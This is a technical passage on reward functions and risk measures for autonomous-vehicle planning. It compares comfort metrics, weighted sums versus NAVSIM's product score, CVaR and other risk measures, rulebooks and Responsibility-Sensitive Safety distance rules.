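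Motion sickness builds up over a whole trip, so its measures add up exposure. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the motion sickness dose value:

MSDV = √( ∫ ã(t)² dt )

Here ã(t) is the acceleration at time *t*, weighted to reflect human sensitivity. A weighted acceleration of 0.5 m/s² that lasts 100 seconds gives a dose of 5. Braking hard at 4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds gives 4.9. The measure captures long, gentle swaying that a limit on peak acceleration would miss, but it doesn't distinguish that swaying from the hard brake. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead predicts passengers' symptoms on a rating scale. Its penalty stays small until the symptoms approach noticeable discomfort, then rises steeply. Passengers differ in how susceptible they are, and the controller learns how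 much weight to give sickness for each passenger.

The international standard ISO 2631 also weights acceleration by frequency, because people tolerate some frequencies of vibration better than others. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) applied the standard to the three seconds before a simulated collision. Late braking produced an average weighted acceleration of 1.52 m/s², and early braking lowered it only slightly, to 1.42. Changing lane cut it by 65 per cent. The calculation covers only horizontal motion, so it leaves out bumps and seat vibration.

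All these measures describe how the car moves and leave out what passengers can see. A car that drives smoothly two metres behind a lorry scores well on all of them. A parked car also scores well, so developers combine comfort with a reward for making progress.

### Measures of speed

Velocity is the most direct measure, but a car can drive fast in the wrong direction. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts speed only when the car is heading the right way along its lane, and divides it by a maximum of 80 km/h. This speed term is twice as large at 60 km/h as at 30 km/h, even on a street with a 30 km/h limit.

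Another approach is to set a target speed and penalise deviations from it. The target is often the speed limit, which may be far too fast in fog or dense traffic. Hang and colleagues set the target to the speed limit or the speed of the vehicle ahead, whichever was lower, and squared the difference between the car's speed and the target. This suits a queue, but the term alone does not favour overtaking a tractor, because a car that matches the tractor's speed incurs no penalty.

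*Progress* is the distance covered towards the destination. It should be measured along the route, since a car may have to drive away from its destination to reach it. NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories on recorded traffic scenes, divides progress by an upper bound. *MORE* (2026) describes this bound as an estimate, made with a reference planner, of how far the car could safely have gone. A car waiting at a red light therefore has little taken off its score, because the reference planner would have waited too. However, NAVSIM's trajectories last only four seconds, and a car that gains ten metres in that time may reach the next queue sooner without arriving at its destination any earlier.

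*Delay* compares the time a car takes with the time it could have taken. Li, Hua and Sun (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections*, score a crossing as

e^(−k(t − t_min) / t_min)

where *t* is the time the car needs to clear the junction, t_min is the time it would need at the legal maximum speed, and *k* sets how fast the score falls. With *k* at 1, a car that takes twice the minimum scores 0.37. Since the formula uses relative delay, losing three seconds on a three-second crossing counts as much as losing ten minutes on a ten-minute drive.

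### Is there a standard for comfort?

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no established comfort standard that developers could apply to a reward function. The prevailing industry standard concerns vibrations that affect the spine, and its results depend on the passenger's age and height and on the length of exposure. The reviewers considered it impractical for cars that carry changing passengers and sometimes nobody. Nine of the papers they reviewed left comfort out of the reward. Only one paper counted headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, as part of comfort. Two penalised hard braking, and the reviewers warned that this penalty could conflict with safety.

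More recent work still doesn't agree on how to measure comfort. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) penalises acceleration above 3 m/s² in either direction and jerk above 5 m/s³. Autoware's *EPDMS Metrics*, documentation for an open-source driving system, allows braking up to 4.05 m/s², lateral acceleration up to 4.89 m/s² and total jerk up to 8.37 m/s³. Braking at 3.5 m/s² is therefore uncomfortable by the first definition but not the second. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models* has terms for distance, speed, lane position and how the drive ends, but none for comfort.

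Benchmarks agree more than reward functions do on how to measure comfort. Bench2Drive follows nuPlan in checking six signals against limits derived from human driving, and Autoware's page lists six such limits for NAVSIM. But these limits reflect how people drive, which may be rougher than their passengers would like. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) defines a normal profile based on what seated occupants tolerate and an aggressive one based on the extremes of human driving. It also removes comfort from the reward and instead restricts the policy at each step to actions within the profile's limits. This rules out uncomfortable driving without a comfort weight, but applying the same limits in an emergency would be dangerous.

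### The weighted sum

Once developers have chosen their attributes, most of them add them up:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

Each *u* is the score for one attribute and each *w* is its weight. Abouelazm and colleagues cite 13 papers that add the terms without weights and nine that use hand-tuned weights. They object that an unweighted sum sets no priorities between the terms, but the sizes of the terms set them implicitly. If a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and a jolt has a penalty of 1, the effect is the same as giving the collision a weight of 1,000.

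Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking*, provide a compact example. Their car drives on a simulated four-lane motorway and receives this reward ten times a second:

r = w_e × r_speed + w_c × r_comfort

r_speed = 2(v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − 1

r_comfort = −(w_a × |Δa| + w_s × |Δδ|)

The speed term rises in a straight line from −1 at the minimum speed to 1 at the maximum. The comfort term penalises changes in acceleration, |Δa|, and steering angle, |Δδ|, since the last step. Collisions and lane violations count towards a separate safety cost with its own limit. That limit is essential because, in light traffic, a baseline that ignored it earned a slightly higher average reward than Liu and colleagues' planner (178.5 against 175.4) but crashed in 11 per cent of its runs, while their planner had no crashes.

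Liu and colleagues call |Δa| jerk, but leaving discounting aside, its total over a drive is the same whether the car brakes suddenly or gradually. Suppose a car goes from coasting to braking at 3 m/s². If it does so in one step, |Δa| is 3. If it takes 15 equal steps, |Δa| is 0.2 each time, which also adds up to 3. Squaring the changes before adding them would separate the two cases, giving 9 for the sudden brake and 0.6 for the gradual one.

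### Weights depend on scales

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the attribute it multiplies. With a weight of 1 for speed in the formula above, a minimum of 10 m/s and a maximum of 30 m/s, one extra metre per second adds 2/20, or 0.10, to the reward at each step. If a developer raises the maximum to 40 m/s, perhaps to cover faster roads, the same increase adds only 2/30, or 0.067. Speed then counts for a third less relative to comfort, even though the weights haven't changed.

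This can change what the car does. Suppose a lane change would let it travel 1 m/s faster for ten seconds, with a total comfort penalty of 8. With the lower maximum, the extra speed adds 100 × 0.10 = 10, so the car changes lane. With the higher maximum, it adds 6.7, so the car stays in its lane.

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* divides each acceleration by a limit before squaring it, and the limit for braking can differ from the one for speeding up. If the limits were 4 m/s² for braking and 2 m/s² for speeding up, the penalty for braking at 2 m/s² would be a quarter of the penalty for speeding up at the same rate. If the limits were based on what the car can physically do, fitting better brakes would lower the penalty for hard braking, even though passengers would find it no more pleasant.

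A term's influence also depends on how often it applies. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the coefficient for comfort ranges from 0 to only 0.0333, compared with 0 to 3 for collisions, but a car can incur the comfort penalty at every step. At the top comfort coefficient, a car loses 1 point for 30 steps of braking above 3 m/s². With a collision coefficient of 1, it loses 2 points for a crash at 10 m/s, because the formula adds 0.1 for each m/s of speed. On these two terms alone, the car should brake that hard for 30 steps only if doing so lowers the chance of a crash by more than 50 percentage points. Nobody proposes this setting for the road, as the coefficients vary at random during training to produce a range of driving styles. But it shows how a comfort penalty can come to compete with safety, as Abouelazm and colleagues feared.

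The zero point can matter too. Adding a constant to the utility of every complete trajectory changes no decision, but adding one to the reward at every step favours longer trajectories if the constant is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. With a range of 10 to 30 m/s, a car stuck in slow traffic at 15 m/s receives −0.5 from the speed term at each step, or −50 over ten seconds at ten steps per second. If a collision ended the drive and carried a penalty smaller than 50, crashing immediately would score better than staying in traffic for those ten seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same problem for a car that faces a blocked road and is penalised for every moment it waits.

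Weights don't always have so much influence. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), varying them had only a minor effect on a planner's results on a hard set of nuPlan scenes, whereas removing whole terms, above all progress, made the results clearly worse. This planner chooses among 128 candidates, so new weights matter only when they change which one it picks. Li and colleagues saw a larger effect when they simulated a car crossing a junction while an oncoming driver turned across its path without giving way. With weights of 0.4 for safety and 0.3 each for efficiency and comfort, the car slowed almost to a halt. With less suitable weights, it changed speed more abruptly and stood still for longer. Both results come from simulation, and the second covers only one type of encounter.

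### When attributes may be added

Even with well-chosen scales, using a sum assumes that a given level of one attribute adds the same utility whatever the levels of the others. In multi-attribute utility theory, an agent that maximises expected utility can use a sum of two attributes if and only if they are *additively independent*, meaning that the ranking of lotteries depends only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels separately, and not on which levels occur together.

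Hard braking does not meet the condition for adding scores, because its value depends on whether the road is blocked. Suppose the road is blocked half the time. One car brakes hard only when the road is blocked, and another brakes hard only when it is clear. Adding a score for braking to a score for the state of the road gives both cars the same average total, since each brakes hard half the time and meets a blocked road half the time, even though the second car runs into obstacles.

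Adding collisions as a third attribute with a large penalty, as most reward functions do, makes the sum rank the two cars correctly, provided that the penalty is large enough relative to the others. However, the comfort term still penalizes a hard brake that saves a child as heavily as an equally hard brake for a plastic bag, although passengers would probably forgive the first more readily.

A weaker condition permits a more flexible formula. One attribute is *utility independent* of another if the ranking of lotteries over the first stays the same whatever fixed level the second takes. If this holds in both directions, the utility function has the form

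U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₁₂u₁u₂

where *u₁* and *u₂* run from 0 to 1 and the three constants add up to 1. If k₁₂ is zero, this is a weighted sum. If k₁ and k₂ are zero, it is a pure product, in which neither attribute is worth anything without the other. The pair of braking and a blocked road fails even this weaker test, because hard braking is the worse choice on a clear road and the better one on a blocked road. The developer can instead set a utility for each combination of braking and road separately, or define a different attribute, such as unnecessary braking.

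Li and colleagues let the weights vary with the situation. When the time to collision is above a critical value, safety, efficiency and comfort each have a weight of one third. Below that value, the weight of safety rises towards 1 and the others shrink. In their simulation, the car crossed the junction more smoothly than with fixed weights. But the weight of safety jumps at the critical value, from 0.33 to 0.75 when the formula's sensitivity constant is 1, so a tiny difference in the estimated time to collision can change how the car ranks its options.

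### Multiplying instead of adding

NAVSIM's driving score combines a product with a weighted average. In the current version, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced, a planned trajectory receives the score

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

EPDMS stands for Extended Predictive Driver Model Score. Its first four terms check for at-fault collisions (NC), leaving the drivable area (DAC), driving against traffic (DDC) and running red lights (TLC). Each is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, except that NC and DDC can also be 0.5, for example when the car hits an object that isn't a road user. As *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains, a complete failure on any of these four makes the whole score zero, whereas the terms in brackets allow compromises.

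Those terms are ego progress (EP), which can take any value from 0 to 1, and four checks that a trajectory passes or fails:

- time to collision (TTC) fails if the car would hit something within 0.9 seconds at its current velocity;
- lane keeping (LK) fails if the car strays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for two seconds without good reason;
- history comfort (HC) applies the six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning to the car's recent and planned motion together;
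- extended comfort (EC) fails if the new plan differs too much from the previous one.

The details of these checks come from Autoware's version of the score. The effect of each weight again depends on how its measure is scaled. Failing a comfort check loses 2 points out of 16, as much as losing 40 per cent of the possible progress. Braking at 4.1 m/s² fails the history comfort check and loses the same number of points as braking at 8 m/s².

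Suppose a pedestrian steps out nine metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. Even if the car reacted instantly, braking at the comfort limit of 4.05 m/s² would stop it less than half a metre from the pedestrian. Braking at 6 m/s² would leave about three metres. The table compares this harder braking with a smooth trajectory that hits the pedestrian. It counts progress as plain distance, although Autoware's version also applies a safety mask. In the weighted sum, each of the four safety checks has a weight of 5, and the weights of all the terms add up to 36.

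| | Brake at 6 m/s² | Drive on and hit the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 1 | 0 |
| Other three safety checks | 1 each | 1 each |
| Progress | 0.8 | 1 |
| Time to collision | 1 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 1 | 1 |
| History comfort | 0 | 1 |
| Extended comfort | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the last five | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| **NAVSIM score** | **0.69** | **0** |
| **Weighted sum** | **0.86** | **0.72** |

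The average of the last five terms doesn't distinguish saving the pedestrian from hitting them. The product scores the collision 0, and the sum scores it 0.72. The sum still ranks these two trajectories correctly, but it gets other cases wrong. It gives 0.86 to a trajectory that runs a red light and is otherwise perfect, and 0.78 to a lawful one that covers a fifth of the possible distance and fails both comfort checks. The product gives them 0 and 0.5. A weight above 16 for each safety check would stop the sum from ranking the red-light trajectory higher, since the other five terms can contribute at most 16.

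NAVSIM also has a filter that partly removes the penalty for necessary hard braking. If the human driver in the recording failed the same check in the same scene, the car's failure doesn't count. Cao and colleagues added the filter so that a car could, for instance, briefly enter the opposite lane to pass an obstacle without penalty. If the human braked as hard for the pedestrian, history comfort would count as a pass and the score would rise from 0.69 to 0.81. The filter doesn't apply to extended comfort, so the car would still lose points for suddenly changing its plan.

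NAVSIM scores from different years may not be comparable. The first version had a single comfort term and divided its weighted sum by 12. The second version's original code had a fault in the filter, which the project fixed on 29 September 2025, according to the change log in GitPedia's *Navsim*. *DriveWLA* (2026) reports results from the corrected code, and *CausalDrive* (2026) marks the older scores it cites.

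Cao and colleagues tested the score on 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's score, which comes from longer simulations in which the planner keeps reacting to traffic. They had to leave out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan doesn't support them in such simulations, so the test provides no evidence about those terms. The two scores also have a similar structure, and their agreement doesn't show that either matches what passengers or other road users want.

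One project can use both sums and products to combine aims. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a weighted sum that included collisions and comfort, used that policy to teach a camera-based model, and tested the model on NAVSIM, which uses a product in its score.

The product works as a firm rule against collisions only when outcomes are certain. NAVSIM scores a trajectory after simulating the outcome, but a car on the road has to choose before the outcome is known. Suppose one plan covers 68 per cent of the possible distance with no risk, passes every other check and scores 0.90. Another covers 84 per cent and would score 0.95, but it has a 5 per cent chance of an at-fault collision with another road user, which would reduce its score to zero. Its expected score is 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 0.90, so a planner that maximised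 the expected score would accept the risk of a crash to travel a few metres further. This can happen because a collision never lowers the score by more than the plan would otherwise have earned.

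## Safety as a measure of risk

Safety is harder to measure than comfort or speed because, as in the cyclist example, serious collisions are too rare to count in ordinary test driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. A car that matches this rate has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 mph, without a fatal accident, so a test of that length could not reliably distinguish it from a car that never has one.

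Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect society to demand a fatality rate from machines a thousand times lower than that of human drivers, or about one death per billion hours of driving. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion miles. At the same average speed of 30 miles per hour, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles come to fewer than 7 million hours, which allows a rough comparison with human drivers but gives almost no evidence about the lower rate. Any change to the planning software would also restart the count. A planner therefore has to act on predictions of harms that its developers have hardly ever observed.

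### Probability times severity

The usual definition of *risk* is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. When an action has many possible outcomes, the products add up:

Risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × H(s′)

H(s′) is the harm in the next state s′, and it is zero for nearly all possible next states. This is the expected utility formula with only harm included.

Severity matters because some collisions do far more harm than others. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 30 m/s releases 36 times as much energy as one at 5 m/s. If harm is proportional to energy, a one-in-36,000 chance of the fast impact is as risky as a one-in-1,000 chance of the slow one. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) uses an energy model of this kind. The model allows for uncertainty in the other vehicle's position, heading and speed, assigns different severities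 to different collision angles, and runs fast enough for a planner to use. Energy is only a rough guide to injury, since pedestrians, unlike car occupants, have no crumple zone to protect them.

Many planners use simpler stand-ins for risk, such as *time to collision*, which is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has 2 seconds. So does a car 4 metres behind and closing at 2 m/s, although its impact would have a twenty-fifth of the energy. A car that follows three metres behind a lorry at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, because the gap isn't closing. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a pair of measures that covers this case. One estimates whether the car could stop if the other vehicle braked hard, and the other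 the immediate danger at current accelerations.

A *risk field* gives every position on the road a danger value that rises near other vehicles and road edges. Liu and colleagues build theirs from bell-shaped curves that depend on the relative motion of the surrounding traffic. A learning system receives this signal at every step, so it can learn to avoid danger without crashing first. But the values have no natural unit, so a position with a value of 2 can't be assumed to be twice as likely to lead to an injury as one with a value of 1 unless somebody has checked the field against real crashes.

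### Four ways to summarise the same harm

Even a planner with accurate probabilities has to reduce each plan's distribution of harm to a value it can compare. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that the average is good enough. They ask whether passengers would be happy to hear that their car does not crash on average. They also point out that judging every plan by its worst possible outcome would keep the car in the garage, because no drive can rule out every crash.

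Between these extremes are several options. At the 95 per cent level, they are:

- A *chance constraint* limits the probability that harm exceeds a set amount, for example by allowing any harm at all in at most 5 per cent of cases.
- *Value at risk* is the smallest amount that harm exceeds in at most 5 per cent of cases.
- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst 5 per cent of cases.

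Suppose manoeuvre A has a 0.1 probability of causing a harm of 1, such as a scraped mirror, and manoeuvre B has a 0.001 probability of causing a harm of 100, such as a serious injury. Otherwise, neither causes any harm.

| | A | B | Better manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.1 | 0.1 | equal |
| Chance of any harm at most 5 per cent? | no | yes | B |
| Value at risk, 95 per cent | 1 | 0 | B |
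| CVaR, 95 per cent | 1 | 2 | A |

For A, harm occurs in 10 per cent of cases, so all of the worst 5 per cent involve harm and both tail measures equal 1. For B, harm occurs in only 0.1 per cent of cases, so value at risk is 0 and would still be 0 if the harm were a million. CVaR is 2 for B because it averages the harm over the worst 5 per cent of cases, made up of 0.1 percentage points with harm of 100 and 4.9 with none.

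Planning software often calculates CVaR from an equivalent formula, where *X* is the harm and *E* stands for the average:

CVaR = min over z of [ z + E(max(X − z, 0)) / 0.05 ]

For B, the minimum is at *z* = 0, which gives 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. For A, it is at *z* = 1, where nothing exceeds *z* and the result is 1.

The choice of level, meaning the share of worst cases that CVaR averages over, matters as much as the choice of risk measure. A and B both have a CVaR of 0.5 over the worst 20 per cent of cases, but over the worst 0.1 per cent A has 1 and B has 100. If every plan has less than a 5 per cent chance of any harm, the 95 per cent CVaR equals the expected harm divided by 0.05, so it ranks the plans exactly as expected harm does. Real collision probabilities are far below 5 per cent, so a planner that applies this CVaR to collisions alone is no more cautious than one that uses expected harm.

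This may be why planners tend to apply CVaR to quantities that go wrong more often. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) applies it to the amount by which the car's clearance falls short of a safe distance, using the worst of several sampled futures. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) scores each candidate trajectory under several predicted futures and subtracts a penalty for the gap between its average score and its average over the worst ones. Suppose one trajectory scores 0.95 in 18 futures and 0.10 in two, while another scores 0.85 in all 20. The first averages 0.865 overall but only 0.10 over its worst tenth of futures. If the penalty is half the gap, its score falls to 0.48, while the second trajectory has no gap and stays at 0.85.

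### What a risk measure should satisfy

Finance faced the question of what makes a risk measure sensible before robotics did. Majumdar and Pavone carry its answer over by imagining an agency that demands a deposit before a robot may operate, large enough to cover the costs it might cause. The risk measure sets the deposit. A *coherent* risk measure satisfies four axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: if one car costs no more than another in every possible outcome, it needs no larger a deposit.
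- *Translation invariance*: a certain extra cost of €100 raises the deposit by €100.
- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- *Subadditivity*: the deposit for two cars together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

They add two more requirements. If costs always rise and fall together, their combined risk must equal the sum of their separate risks. Two cars with the same probabilities of the same costs must also have the same risk. Expected cost, worst-case cost and CVaR satisfy all six requirements.

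Value at risk is not subadditive, which means that the figure for two risks combined can exceed the sum of their separate figures. Suppose a car passes two cyclists, and each pass has an independent 4 per cent chance of causing a harm of size 1. At the 95 per cent level, each pass has a value at risk of 0. The two passes together have a 7.8 per cent chance of harm and a value at risk of at least 1. Chance constraints have the same weakness, which matters for software that replans ten times a second. If a planner used up an allowance of one in a million in every cycle and the risks were independent, an hour's driving would carry a 3.5 per cent chance of a collision.

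Another popular measure, the average plus a multiple of the variance, fails monotonicity. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chances, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first is never worse, but it is rated as riskier, at 3.75 against 3.44, because its costs are more spread out. The final score in *RiSE-Drive* includes a penalty for variation between predicted futures. A large enough penalty of this kind can also make a planner reject a trajectory because it does unusually well in one predicted future.

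CVaR breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory. If B's harm were 99, CVaR would still favour A, by 1 to 1.98. But if a level crossing had a 90 per cent chance of closing and cancelling either manoeuvre, the CVaRs would fall to 0.2 for A and 0.198 for B. CVaR would then favour B, although the crossing affects both plans equally.

A limit on CVaR can also make a planner reject a plan that it is certain to accept a moment later. Suppose a traffic light ahead is equally likely to be red or green. Red leads to a cost of 20, and green leads to a cost of 30, 10 or 0 with equal chances. The planner accepts a plan only if the worst two-thirds of cases cost at most 20 on average. Once the light is visible, that average is 20 for either colour, so the planner accepts the plan. Before then, the worst two-thirds are the red cases and the green cases that cost 30, which average 22.5, so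 the planner rejects it. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end. This removes the conflict but produces a number that is harder to interpret.

CVaR is always at least as large as value at risk, which gives it a practical advantage. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk-Aware Robotics* that a plan that keeps CVaR within a limit therefore also meets the corresponding chance constraint. However, the planner will reject some plans that the chance constraint would have allowed.

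### Four places for safety

A risk measure gives a planner a number but doesn't settle how that number should affect the choice. For a car behind a cyclist, four arrangements lead to different conditions for overtaking:

| Place for safety | When the car may overtake |
|---|---|
| Weighted term | The time saved outweighs the added risk |
| Limit on expected cost | Total expected harm stays within a budget |
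| Ranked rules | No other plan does better on a higher rule |
| Distance rules | Every gap stays above a calculated minimum |

### A weighted term

The simplest approach is to include risk in the utility function alongside comfort and progress. The planner can then always choose an action, even when every option is dangerous, and it takes probability into account. After a near miss, investigators can trace the calculation and see whether a probability or a penalty was wrong. A strict rule against hitting other vehicles can lead to worse decisions. When a crash is likely, the rule might make a car accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of escape instead of braking and having a minor collision.

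The weakness is that a large enough time saving can justify any risk. In the earlier cyclist example, overtaking saves 17.44 seconds. With a collision penalty of 50 million seconds, the car overtakes if the chance of a collision is below one in 2.9 million. If the same software drove a bus with 40 passengers and counted each passenger's time, the saving would be 40 times as large, so the bus would overtake at any risk below one in 72,000. The cyclist would face up to 40 times the risk because the bus carries more people. A higher penalty would lower both thresholds, but the bus's would still be 40 times as high as the car's.

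### A limit on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps safety out of the reward and gives it a budget:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γ_cᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here *r* is the reward for speed and comfort, *c* is the safety cost, *d* is the budget, and the two discount factors can differ. No gain in speed can justify exceeding *d*, regardless of the number of passengers.

A common training method adjusts the weight on safety, λ, to meet the budget. It maximises the reward minus λ times the safety cost, raising λ when the policy exceeds the budget and lowering it when the policy is under budget. Developers choose an acceptable total safety cost instead of a weight, which may be easier than guessing how many seconds of travel time a collision is worth.

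Liu and colleagues use this method for part of their overtaking planner, which also discards any candidate trajectory whose predicted cost exceeds a budget. The planner had no crashes in light traffic. Over 100 simulated drives at each higher density, it avoided crashes in 97.8 per cent of drives in medium traffic and 91.6 per cent in dense traffic. The best of the other learned planners managed 78.5 per cent in dense traffic. A simple rule-based driver had no collisions at any density, although the surrounding traffic followed the same driving model, which may have helped it. The learned planner's average safety cost more than doubled between light and dense traffic, so a planner that meets its budget in one kind of traffic may not meet it in another.

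How well a budget limits risk also depends on how the cost is defined. On top of the risk field, Liu and colleagues add the same 5 points for a collision as for leaving the lane. Because the budget applies to an average, it would also treat manoeuvres A and B from the earlier table as equally acceptable, whereas a limit on CVaR could distinguish them.

Risk limits can also be impossible to meet. If another driver cuts in sharply, every available action may exceed the limit, which leaves a planner with a strict constraint no permitted action. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that requiring zero risk at every step can cause this problem. Its controller is allowed to exceed the limit up to a cap, with a penalty for the excess. The penalty reintroduces a trade-off between risk and performance, but only within the cap.

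### Ranked rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used on its cars. A *rulebook* is a set of rules ordered by priority. Each rule scores a trajectory by how badly the trajectory breaks it. A speed rule, for example, can count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important rule.

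A car can therefore cross a double white line to avoid an obstacle, but no gain in comfort or speed can make up for a worse collision score. Unlike a strict limit, a rulebook always yields an action, because the car chooses the least bad violation. Two rules can stay unranked if nobody has a reason to put one above the other. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the lower rules from local driving data while keeping the safety rules fixed above them. Even malicious data could not then weaken the safety rules, though this protection covers only the harms that those rules measure.

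Strict ranking violates the continuity axiom, as discussed earlier, because a car will give up any amount of time to remove a tiny risk. In practice, two trajectories also almost never have exactly the same collision risk, so the top rule would determine nearly every choice, and the rules on comfort and progress would rarely matter.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule its own risk measure ρ and acceptable limit γ. A trajectory's score on the rule is

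max(ρ − γ, 0)

All risks at or below the limit score zero, so lower-ranked rules can then determine the choice. In the paper's example, a car is driving at 15 m/s and pedestrians are walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and some are more likely to if the car slows, because they think it is letting them cross. The collision rule measures harm by the square of the impact speed.

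| Plan | Chance of a collision | Speed squared at impact | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1 per cent | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1 per cent | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | none | 0 |
| Keep going, but move 1 metre over | 0 | none | 0 |

Putting collisions first leaves most of the decision open, because the best plan depends on how the collision rule measures risk and where it sets the limit. If the rule allows a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the best plan is to keep going, since that breaks no other rule. If it allows only a smaller chance, the car should either brake hard or move over, depending on how far the lane rule lets it stray. If the rule instead limits the worst case, with a limit of at least 175 but below 225, the best plan is to slow gently, even though that has the highest expected harm of the four plans, almost eight times that of keeping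 going.

The limit also creates an abrupt change in how the car values safety. Suppose the collision rule accepts a risk of up to one in a million. The car will then accept an hour's delay to reduce the risk from 1.01 in a million to one in a million, but not a one-second delay to reduce it from one in a million to zero. It is hard to see why a small reduction in risk should be worth so much above the limit and nothing below it.

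Finding the best policy is harder when the planner can only test risks by simulation. For this case, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents an algorithm that goes through the rules in order, each time keeping the policies that meet the limit or, if none do, those that come closest. It can stop at any time and report how far its answer might be from the best one. This guarantee requires a known bound on how fast each risk can change as the policy changes, which developers would have to estimate for real traffic. The paper tests the algorithm on a motorway merge with CVaR rules for collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort.

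The order of the rules may depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark built on rulebooks, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above traffic rules and drive against the flow of traffic.

### Distance rules

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye, avoids estimating collision probabilities when it judges a manoeuvre. It translates the legal duty of care into five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another. Each rule becomes a formula. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

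d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. In the worst case that the formula covers, the front car brakes at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at *a* during its response time ρ and then brakes at b_min. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder once its response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again.

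Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is half a second and *a* is 2 m/s². The required gap depends heavily on what the rear car assumes about braking:

| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s², rear car at 4 m/s² or more | 40 metres |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45 metres |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65 metres |
| Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s², rear car manages only 2 m/s² | 96 metres |

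RSS is attractive because its safety can be proved instead of tested over billions of miles. If the assumptions hold and the rear car responds as required, it never hits the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and conclude that there would be no accidents if every road user followed the rules. A car can also check each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation fast. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that cars following RSS do not collide along the direction of travel.

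The proof doesn't cover a front car that brakes harder than b_max, and the rear car can't determine how hard the front car can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and want regulators to set the values. A higher b_max covers more cases but requires larger gaps and slows traffic.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, argue that a car doesn't reliably know its own braking ability, because that ability changes with tyre wear, brake temperature, slope, bends and the road surface. If the car always used settings that are safe on an icy hill, few people would want to use it on a dry road. They propose dividing driving conditions into small categories, each with its own limits and proof of safety. The car might still pick the wrong category, so safety would still depend on the probability of that mistake.

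Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the original formula, which assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car holds its speed for a response time of one second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula requires no distance between them, because the rear car needs 45 metres to stop and the front car needs 50. But two seconds after the front car starts braking, the rear car has travelled 36 metres and the front car only 32. Unless they started at least 4 metres apart, they collide before either stops. The researchers add a formula for such cases.

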